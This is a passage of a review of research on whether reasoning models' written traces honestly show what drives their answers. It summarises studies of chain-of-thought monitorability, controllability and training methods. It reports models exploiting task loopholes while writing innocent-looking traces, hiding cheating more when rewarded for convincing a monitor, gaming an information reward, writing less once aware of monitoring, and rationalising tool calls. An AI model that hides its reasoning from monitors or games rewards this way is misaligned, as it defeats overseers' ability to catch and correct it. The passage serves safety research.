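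Guan and colleagues describe side effects of training that can encourage or discourage disclosure. Reinforcement learning in effect searches for the traces that best help the model solve its task. If writing "the note says £52" helps the model remember that number through a long trace, training will encourage the sentence. A length limit or a reward for brevity will discourage it. Reinforcement learning can also produce traces that rationalise whatever behaviour earned the reward.

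Most of the evidence on which effect wins comes from hint tests on copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

### An early gain

Chen and colleagues used their hint tests to follow models through reinforcement learning and found that disclosure improved early on, then levelled off. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a study by a Harvard team, is named for this kind of improvement, which occurs even though the reward doesn't target it. The study examines how general the improvement is.

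They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, using GRPO with rewards only for accuracy and format. The training questions covered mathematics, code, science and instruction following (meeting explicit conditions in a request, such as a word limit). Some runs used one kind of question and others a mixture, and the main runs lasted 800 steps. At intervals during training, they added hints to test questions and had another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, check the traces for the hints' influence. They scored the results with g-mean², on which random guessing scores about 0.25.

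The table shows how much the score rose, averaged over both models and over tests on science, code and general knowledge.

| Training questions | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

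The team's method of calculating these gains exaggerates the contrast between the two phases. The early figure is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score. Scores vary from one saved copy of the model to the next, so the best of several will usually beat the starting score even if training has changed nothing. The later figure is measured from that best score, so a high early score due to chance makes later progress look smaller. This bias may account for much of the 0.06 gain from science questions. It is less likely to explain a gain of 0.17, and Guan and colleagues found a similar early rise in much larger models.

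The gain in disclosure also depended heavily on the training questions. When Qwen3-4B trained on science questions alone, its score fell slightly on science and much more on code and on tests for sandbagging. So two developers could use the same reward-only method with the same kind of reward and get opposite effects on disclosure.

Instruction-following questions helped most, but mainly in combination with other kinds. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.63 with all four kinds of question and at 0.54 without instruction following. The distilled model reached 0.50 with all four kinds and 0.42 without instruction following, but only 0.39 with instruction-following questions alone.

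The team also trained models for 600 steps on the other three kinds, then 600 on instruction following. This gave the highest peaks, 0.64 and 0.57. These models trained for 1,200 steps, compared with 800 for the others, so part of the advantage may come from longer training, although the later gains in the table suggest that extra steps alone don't add much.

Accuracy kept improving in most of the runs, but its relationship with the monitorability score varied by model and subject. For the distilled model, accuracy and monitorability rose together on mathematics but often moved in opposite directions on other subjects. For Qwen3-4B, the relationship was negative on mathematics and positive on code. Reliance on the trace seems to behave differently from disclosure, since in Xin's box-swapping task it rose closely with the ability to do the task in writing. A model may therefore rely more on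 its trace as it improves without disclosing more of what else influenced its answers.

### What changed inside the models

The Harvard team examined two possible sources of the gains. One was the entropy of the models' responses, which is low when a model tends to write much the same thing each time. Copies saved during training mostly had higher monitorability when their entropy was lower, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the distilled model on medical examination questions. The team suggests that a model becomes easier to monitor as it settles into fewer patterns of reasoning. But entropy tends to fall during reinforcement learning while monitorability rises, so the two would correlate across saved copies even if neither affected the other.

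The team also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a Transformer draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Copies with higher scores attended more to the prompt while writing both the trace and the answer, and less to the trace while writing the answer.

This could explain why instruction-following questions helped. Taking away reward whenever a model overlooks a condition in the prompt encourages it to read the prompt carefully, and in a hint test the hint is in the prompt. The model might well write "the note says £52" because it has learned to consider everything in the prompt. If so, it might not disclose influences from outside the prompt, such as the bias towards yes or no that Arcuschin and colleagues found with paired questions.

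The attention results also led the team to warn of a "false sense of monitorability". A model could read the note, settle on £52 and mention the note in its trace, even though the trace played no part in the answer. That model would score high on disclosure but low on reliance. The paper's summary attributes the gains to narrower outputs and attention to the prompt "rather than stronger causal reliance on reasoning traces".

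Another of the paper's tests makes that claim doubtful. The team changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the model's final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, copies that scored higher on the hint tests also followed the altered conclusion more often on most tasks. For the distilled model, the pattern held on competition mathematics but varied elsewhere. This direct test deserves more weight than attention averaged over a network, which is a crude guide to what a model uses. However, it only measures whether the model accepts the last lines of a trace, not whether the earlier steps mattered, and on some question sets a larger model had written the trace. The safest reading is that disclosure can rise with or without reliance on the trace, depending on the model.

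### Hard questions and long traces

Training on hard problems nearly eliminated the benefit. The team sorted mathematics problems by how often the distilled model solved them in sixteen attempts, then trained separate copies on easier, harder and mixed sets for 400 steps. Average monitorability was 0.39 after the easier problems, 0.36 after the mixed set and 0.21 after the harder ones. On mathematics tests, it was 0.45 after the easier problems and 0.06 after the harder ones, far below the score for random guessing. The team attributes this to a lack of reward, since a model that rarely finds a correct answer gets too little to settle into consistent patterns. This is plausible, because the model trained on harder problems also gained much less accuracy.

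Both models also disclosed less on harder test questions, scoring lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones and lower on large logic puzzles than on small ones. This is consistent with the argument from necessity, according to which hard tasks force a model to put its working in the trace, because a hint removes the need for working. A model that can't solve the puzzle can take the suggested answer in a single step, which it doesn't need to write down. The argument still applies when a model has to do the work itself, but it doesn't show that a model will disclose a shortcut, however hard the question.

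The evidence on length is less consistent. Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are generally more monitorable, both when they let a finished model think for longer and when a model's traces grew during training. The Harvard team varied the maximum length during training and found that higher limits led to lower scores. The distilled model averaged 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although accuracy improved slightly.

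These results can both be true. A given model discloses more when it writes more, but training with a generous length limit may teach a model to ramble, so that the relevant sentence is missing or hard to find. Despite the usual worry about brevity, training with a tight limit need not suppress disclosure, at least for a very small model and a limit that still allows several pages of text.

### Larger runs at OpenAI

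Guan and colleagues used their full set of tests to track two OpenAI training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose considerably at the start of both runs, then stayed largely steady except for a marked dip midway through the Codex Max run. These changes mostly matched changes in the length of the traces. The team concludes that reinforcement learning does not meaningfully degrade monitorability at this scale, but stresses that it tracked only two runs.

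In the o3 run, scores fell on three of the simpler tests as training went on, which an average over many tests can hide. The decline on one of them, the sandbagging test, was mostly noise. The other two were sets of multiple-choice questions with an added hint, which the team modelled on Chen and colleagues' method. These two are the most similar to the tests other researchers use to measure disclosure. Guan and colleagues think o3's scores on them probably fell because it wrote shorter traces for these questions over time. Shorter traces are what one would expect if reinforcement learning trims text that the answer doesn't need.

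In another experiment, the team deliberately rewarded a model of about o4-mini's size for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, at first because the traces became much shorter, and later because some were just a filler word such as "Weasel". The tests can therefore detect a general collapse, and neither of the two ordinary runs had one. But the average would barely change if a model stopped disclosing only one kind of behaviour. When the team penalised another model only for mentioning three particular topics, just one of thirteen tests showed a decline.

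Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in the Google comparison run that Cheng quotes. This also suggests that training on answers has little effect on how much models disclose in their traces.

By late 2026, OpenAI had reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind had acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). We therefore can't assume that the steady averages of 2025 hold for the newest models. Reinforcement learning may not have caused the declines, because these models also differ from their predecessors in size, architecture and data.

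### Control over the trace

Disclosure is more reassuring if a model can't choose what to leave out. Researchers measure a model's ability to make this choice, called controllability, by checking whether it follows instructions about its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described a set of more than 13,000 tasks for this purpose. Each combines an ordinary question with an instruction, such as to reason only in lower-case letters, avoid certain words or add a given word to every sentence.

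Thirteen reasoning models followed the instruction they were given in 0.1% to 15.4% of their traces. They usually understood it, and many wrote in the trace that they were breaking it but kept doing so. Telling them that the trace was being monitored raised compliance slightly. Prompts found by automated search raised it further, but these gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

The team tracked controllability in a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no examples of reasoning in between. Controllability fell by more than a factor of ten over the run. A supporter of unshaped traces could take this as evidence that rewarding answers makes a trace harder to manipulate, and so more trustworthy.

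A less favorable possibility is that the model became worse at following instructions in general, including instructions about its trace. Training on mathematics problems doesn't reward following instructions about style, and a habit that training never uses can fade without months of training. The model would still be less able to censor its trace on request, but this protection might disappear once a developer taught it to follow instructions again, as all developers of commercial products do.

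By contrast, OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The two findings don't strictly conflict, since the March result came from one small model trained on one subject. Training on a broader mixture of tasks may teach a model to control its trace when instructed.

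The finding about text from other models matters for guided training because cold starts and distillation both use such text, as did the midtraining of Olmo 3's base model. A model that has copied thousands of traces in one style may have learned that traces have a style, which could help it adopt a different one when asked. If so, the examples that make a trace readable may also make it easier to edit. However, OpenAI's result concerns model-generated data in general and does not single out cold starts.

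The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same upward trend when it asked frontier models, in tests before release, to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, 凤凰网 reports, but still had trouble keeping it up in traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI gives no figures for how often models do this without being asked. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn that a monitor is watching. In the March tests, the same kind of information had made only a slight difference.

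### Working without a trace

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything can also weigh a hint that way. In AISI's December 2026 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. When models had to answer mathematics problems without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

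These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how many steps the model performs silently. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because of a single difficult idea. Still, the argument from necessity applies only to reasoning that a model has to write out, and models can now do much more without writing it out. Following a stray note and inventing a booking fee to justify it is far easier than solving a 40-minute problem. A current model doesn't need to write such a decision down, so if it discloses the note, it does so out of habit.

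Reward-only training doesn't seem to be the main cause of this change. In its November study, OpenAI links better reasoning without a trace to lower perplexity in the base model and to some changes of architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, the same loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*ᵢ for *i* = 1 to *N*)

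Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave the *i*th token of a text with *N* tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a model that gives every correct token one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers try to lower perplexity throughout pretraining, long before they decide how to train the trace.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity reliably lead to finished models that can do more without a reasoning trace. These base models also tend to be newer and larger, so it's unclear from the correlation alone which of the three properties matters. The distinction may make little difference to a developer, since the three come together.

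A change in architecture could have a more abrupt effect. Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning must pass through the trace assumes an ordinary Transformer. A looped Transformer runs its layers several times before it writes each token, so the results of late layers can reach early layers without passing through the text. Draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer. If so, some reasoning that its predecessors had to write down could now happen between tokens.

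OpenAI describes how well a model can control its reasoning traces and how well it performs without them as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model may be able to work without a trace and still write everything down. But OpenAI expects increases in both together to make traces less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. AISI's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), also reports that the properties behind monitorability are weakening. Much of the pressure on monitorability comes from pretraining and architecture, so it would affect models trained with either R1-Zero's or R1's recipe.

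### Runs over time and comparisons between methods

Almost all of these results show how one model changes during reinforcement learning, not whether reward-only training leads to more disclosure than guided training. Both of the Harvard team's models had learned from long example traces before the study began, so the early gain shows what rewards add after guided training. The gain might be larger from a base model, which has more to learn, or it might not appear at all if the examples supplied the habit of commenting on the prompt. OpenAI has not published what its two models had learned from before the runs that Guan and colleagues followed. The Olmo 3 run did start from a base model, but that study measured the model's control over its trace, and a model can lack that control while disclosing very little.

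Comparing reasoning models with ordinary chat models doesn't show whether reward-only training makes models disclose what moved their answers. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models mention hints more often than chat models. Chen and colleagues tested R1 in this way, as did Chua and Evans in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* But R1 and the chat models both had guided training, and R1 also had a great deal of reinforcement learning and writes far longer traces. The informative comparison would be between R1 and R1-Zero.

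The clearest test of guidance comes from Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, who add a stage of training that targets the trace itself. It rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output, in the sense of mutual information:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

The first term is the uncertainty about what the model will answer, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace. Suppose a model answers the ticket problem with £49 half the time and £52 the other half. The mutual information is 1 bit if its traces always make clear which answer is coming, and 0 if they read the same in both cases.

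The method needs neither labelled examples of bad behaviour nor a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to evade one. It also doesn't lower the reward for an admission, unlike the penalties that taught models to hide their cheating. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the extra stage helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the trace more relevant to the final answer.

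Guided training can produce traces that reveal more if the developer chooses the right target, which was not the case with R1's examples or its language reward. But a trace can be informative about the output without disclosing what caused it. From "With a £3 booking fee, the total is £52", a reader can tell exactly which answer is coming, so the sentence earns the full bit even though it doesn't mention the note that produced the answer.

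## Evidence that separates a faithful explanation from a readable one

No single test is enough to show that a trace is faithful. The booking-fee trace could pass a reliance test while leaving out the note, and a trace that mentions the note could pass a hint test without affecting the answer.

A trace that explains an answer should therefore pass several tests that a merely readable trace could fail. In the ticket problem, the model's answer shouldn't be fixed at £49 before it has worked out the fares. Changing the £21 to £31 should lead to £59, not to some other number. The trace should mention anything in the question that changes the answer, and it shouldn't include as reasons things that made no difference. Where researchers can look inside the network, they should find it calculating the fares it writes down.

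### Written steps and internal steps

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, produces its outputs. They built a partial copy of the network from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they mapped which features influenced one another and the output. Since the map describes the copy, they checked it by suppressing or swapping the same features in the original model.

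For example, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The map showed a Texas step between Dallas and Austin, alongside a more direct route. When the team swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the Texas step without writing it down.

The same method can also show whether a written step matches the model's computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes three cases. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, which matched its written steps. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to that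 answer. The written working can look plausible in all three cases.

Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but one path in its network had estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. Anthropic suggests that this mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums from people's explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them. If so, human examples can teach a model to describe a method it doesn't use. Writing the steps before the answer at least gives the model a chance to use them.

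These cases show what can happen but not how often it does. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from those successes. It captures only part of the computation, so Claude may have done some calculation for the cosine that the researchers missed. The positive match for the square root is stronger evidence. At the time, researchers needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, which made the method impractical for traces as long as R1's.

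### Whether the answer comes before the trace

A quicker way to look inside a model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the network's activations, such as the model's eventual answer. If a probe can predict the answer early in the trace, much of the rest may be unnecessary.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final multiple-choice answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the opening part of a trace. They gave the same text to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it to name the answer the trace had reached, or to report that it hadn't reached one yet. They then scored how quickly the probes improved compared with Gemini as each saw more of the trace, with 0 meaning that both improved at the same rate.

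| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict the answer early in the trace, while the text revealed it much later. On the science questions, R1's text and activations revealed the answer at almost the same rate, but GPT-OSS-120B still showed a sizeable difference between the two. Cutting the traces short and making the models answer produced the same pattern.

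For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, with no change in the probe's confidence. For a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. When R1 wrote in the trace that the question was about Python 3, it corrected its answer and the probe's prediction changed too.

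A trace that gives its answer late may still fairly describe weighing the options. Stopping the model early gives better evidence of how much the text mattered. When the team stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on the general-knowledge questions with 68% fewer tokens, so most of the skipped text made little difference to whether the answer was right.

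The study also helps answer Marjanović and colleagues' question of whether each "wait" marks a real doubt. R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation in about 2% of steps in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other traces. Such steps are some evidence of uncertainty, although R1 also wrote them when the probe was highly confident. They didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. The order varied between models and sets of questions, and the result depended on how the team defined a change.

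Boppana and colleagues found that the probes could generally predict larger models' answers earlier than smaller models', which fits the view that a model's reliance on its written reasoning depends on how hard the task is for it. But they tested R1 and models distilled from it, not R1-Zero, so the results don't show what guidance changed.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to study whether a model would decide to call a software tool, such as a weather service. They tested two smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Given one request that would lead to a tool call and one that wouldn't, the probe ranked the first higher more than 90% of the time, before the model had written anything. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the trace in over 80% of cases.

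The probe may partly have been detecting whether a suitable tool was available, rather than a decision. To test whether the activations influenced the decision, the team calculated the average difference between activations before tool calls and those before other responses. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model ran. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the change. A similar adjustment based on an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

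A user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Normally, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. After the adjustment, it noted in its trace that the tool only changed the volume, but concluded that the right response was to set the volume to 100. On the same set of requests, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's switches to a tool call. In 53 of them, Qwen had invented facts, settings or user wishes in its trace to support the call.

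Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret these traces as rationalisations. However, they adjusted the activations throughout the response, so the adjustment may have distorted the trace, and the distorted trace may then have led the model to call the tool. In that case, the trace would be badly reasoned but would still have helped cause the decision. Consistent with this, the adjustment reversed 62% of Qwen's decisions when the model wrote a trace and 29% when it didn't. That difference might also arise because a longer response gives the adjustment more tokens to affect. Giving the distorted trace to an unadjusted copy of the model would show whether the text alone could change the decision.

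### Rewarding reliance and sufficiency

Developers could also reward a faithfulness score directly, but the score would then be weaker evidence of faithfulness, because training reinforces anything that raises it, including tricks unrelated to faithfulness. A model rewarded for sufficiency could copy the question into its trace. A model rewarded for reliance could avoid committing to an answer until the end, because Yu and colleagues' reliance score is higher when the answer becomes probable late in the trace.

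Yu and colleagues tried both rewards without using any worked examples. In separate runs, they added either the reliance score or the sufficiency score to the usual reward for a correct answer:

total reward = answer reward + weight × trace score

A weight of 1 gave the best balance, raising both scores while keeping accuracy about the same as with the answer reward alone. On tasks the model could hardly do, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy because it gave the model no new information about how to solve them.

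The gain in sufficiency remained on the stricter score that ignores restatements of the question, so restatement can't explain all of it. Rewarding one score also generally raised the other, which is some independent confirmation. But longer traces tend to score higher on both, so extra length could explain both increases.

The rewarded traces contained more concrete steps and explicit calculations than traces from models trained on worked examples, but their vocabulary was less varied. The narrower vocabulary matters little if the reader wants to check the working. GPT-4o-mini made these judgements and also supplied the sufficiency reward during training, so a different judge would be a better check. Hint tests would be better still, because neither reward directly targets disclosure.

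### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, added a reward for informative traces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Like the method in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, it uses the mutual information between the trace and the output. For each response, they estimate this as

ln *p*(output | its own trace) − ln [average of *p*(output | trace) over the group]

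Each probability also depends on the question, and the group is the sixteen traces that the model writes for that question. Suppose the output £49 has a probability of 0.90 after the trace that produced it and an average probability of 0.45 across all sixteen. The estimate is then ln(0.90/0.45), or about 0.69. If every trace makes £49 equally probable, the estimate is 0. A trace therefore scores higher when it makes its own output more probable than the other traces do.

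The team also derived a limit on how much a trace can help a monitor that already has the question. If *I* is the information the trace adds about a property of the output, measured with natural logarithms, an ideal monitor's accuracy can rise by at most √(2*I*). With *I* = 0.02, for example, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. A trace must therefore reveal something about the output to help, but it can reveal a lot and still leave out the property that matters.

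They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with loopholes. In the first, the model could pass a coding task by writing code that worked only for the two tests it had seen. In the second, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a math problem. In the third, the model had to translate a theorem into the formal language Lean, but any translation that compiled was rewarded, even if it changed the theorem's meaning.

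When trained on the task reward alone, the models learned to hide how they got their output on the mathematics and Lean tasks, although nothing penalised the trace. They wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, including some correct steps, and then used the loophole in the output. This weakens the case for leaving traces unshaped, because leaving the trace free of pressure did not keep it informative. The team had encouraged the models to explore loopholes on the coding and mathematics tasks, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen in normal training.

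Adding a reward for convincing a monitor made the hiding worse on all three tasks. Adding the information reward as well made the monitor much more accurate and reduced cheating, though some cheating remained on the Lean task. GPT-5.4-mini then rated the final traces on Emmons and colleagues' scales. Legibility was at least 3.9 out of 4 in every case. The table shows coverage, or how completely the trace sets out the reasoning.

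| Rewards used in training | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

This is unusually direct evidence that a readability score can miss the problem, because the traces were almost perfectly legible even when they revealed little about how the model had produced its output. Coverage is a better measure, but it can also mislead. On the mathematics task, the monitor reward raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 even as the monitor became worse at catching the cheating. A rater may see a complete calculation and not realise that the model used a loophole instead.

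To see whether a model would exploit the information reward, the team trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and explained the reward in the prompt. The answer appeared at least twice in 3.8% of traces with the standard prompt, 55.1% when the prompt included a statement that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers, and 26.0% when it included a full description of the reward and ways to exploit it. The judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of traces. Anwar and colleagues consider the effect on the information score small, but the score rose by about a quarter in the run with the most copying. Telling a model about the reward seems to encourage at least some behaviour that doesn't make its traces more explanatory.

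The tests cover properties of the output, such as whether the code is a hack. The team acknowledges that its theory may not apply to monitoring the computation that produced the output. For that purpose, a higher information score is not enough without results from editing the trace or evidence from inside the model.

### Changing how the model learns

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, took another approach. They left the reward unchanged and altered how the model learned from it. In their view, information from the prompt should reach the answer through the trace, instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. They set three conditions, where *P* is the prompt, *C* the trace and *A* the answer:

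- **Sufficiency:** *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, so the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- **Completeness:** *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to 0, so the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the trace is known.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

None of the three conditions guarantees the others, and meeting all three doesn't guarantee disclosure. The booking-fee trace would meet all three if the model really used the fee to get £52, but the reader still wouldn't learn about the note.

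The team's most consistent method, CoT Gradient, keeps the usual responses and rewards but lets only the trace tokens contribute directly to updates of the model's weights. This is meant to train the model to reach its answer through the trace rather than straight from the prompt. On a code-repair task, models trained normally learned to pass the visible tests with a table of memorised answers but almost never revealed this in their traces. Models trained with CoT Gradient still cheated, but they usually wrote the table in the trace.

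In the most useful test, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. With normal reward-only training, the model became less likely over time to mention a hint it followed. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit mentions stayed steady, and the rate on a looser measure of mention levelled off at about 90%. Both versions followed wrong hints at similar rates and were equally accurate without hints. Neither had trained on hints, so practice on the test can't explain the difference.

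This result also limits how far we can generalise from the early gains in disclosure under reward-only training. But the experiment used only one 7-billion-parameter model, and following an explicit hint is simpler than many shortcuts, so it doesn't show that CoT Gradient would expose every shortcut.

Jia and colleagues also compared their measures with how often two finished models explicitly mentioned hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints that had changed its answer 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Most of the measures also scored Qwen higher, but one measure of necessity, which compares a model's answers with and without access to the trace, scored the distilled model higher. The team treats this as an error in the measure. But the distilled model may have relied more on its trace while disclosing less, so a test of disclosure can't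 settle whether a measure of reliance is right. That possibility would fit Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that traces changed distilled models' answers especially often.

### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would train four copies of one base model, preferably one pretrained on as few reasoning traces as possible. The first copy would get only reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. The second would learn from worked examples before the same reinforcement learning, and the third would learn from the examples alone. The fourth would learn from equally readable examples that belonged to other questions, then get the same reinforcement learning.

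The irrelevant examples would help show whether the benefit comes from readable text or from a method that the model can use. If these examples increased reliance as much as relevant ones did, teaching a method couldn't be the explanation. Another copy of the model could learn from correct but terse examples, to separate the effect of the method from the effect of presenting it clearly. The researchers would need to repeat each kind of training several times, because a difference between single runs could be chance.

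Researchers should compare saved copies of the models that have similar accuracy when they write a trace and similar accuracy when they answer directly. Otherwise, one copy might rely on its trace more only because it is worse at answering directly. The traces should also be of similar length and answer the same questions, since longer traces tend to score higher on reliance and, as Guan and colleagues found, on monitorability. Researchers shouldn't match lengths by penalizing long traces during training, because the penalty would itself shape the traces. The results without length matching matter too, because if training on examples increases reliance partly by teaching models to write more, matching for length would hide that benefit.

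People would then read the traces and explain what the steps and recurring words mean. The researchers would edit individual steps to check whether the answer changed as expected, and use probes to find when the model had settled on its answer. They would test disclosure with hints that none of the copies had seen in training. Paired questions would help find influences that aren't written in the prompt. The researchers should not use any of these scores as a reward or to decide when to stop training.

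The main views make different predictions:

| View | Readability | Reliance | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance makes traces interpretable | Higher with relevant examples than with rewards alone | Higher with relevant examples than with irrelevant ones or rewards alone | Higher only if the examples show disclosure |
| Traces are best left unshaped | Stays good with rewards alone | Similar across methods on problems that need a trace | Highest with rewards alone |
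| Traces explain little | Follows the style of the examples, even irrelevant ones | Depends little on what the steps mean | Low with every method |
| Reliance depends on ability | No clear prediction | Similar once ability is matched | No clear prediction |

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives one reason to expect unshaped traces to be informative: training doesn't penalize the model for anything it writes in them. Anwar and colleagues' results with the task reward alone suggest that the lack of a penalty isn't enough to make traces informative on every task. If relevant examples raised readability and reliance but lowered disclosure, both sides of the dispute over guidance would be partly right.

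Researchers also need to predict which rewards are likely to cause trouble. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for this and tests it in experiments. A developer could use such a framework to choose a reward before training, then check the result with tests that weren't used to make the choice.

Researchers have done parts of this experiment. Yu and colleagues compared reward-only training with training on examples followed by rewards, but didn't match accuracy or trace length. Han and colleagues tested all three combinations of examples and rewards on MiMo-7B, but only with planted arguments. Valmeekam and colleagues used irrelevant traces followed by reinforcement learning, though mainly on mazes. Jia and colleagues tested disclosure with unfamiliar hints but didn't compare guided and reward-only training.

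Olmo 3 would be an easier place to start, because its 7-billion-parameter guided and reward-only versions already exist. Researchers could run the same edits, probes and hint tests on both and compare questions on which their accuracy is similar. This would show whether the two full training recipes differ in how much the models rely on their traces and disclose hints, as well as in readability. It wouldn't isolate the effect of worked examples, because the guided version also had preference training.
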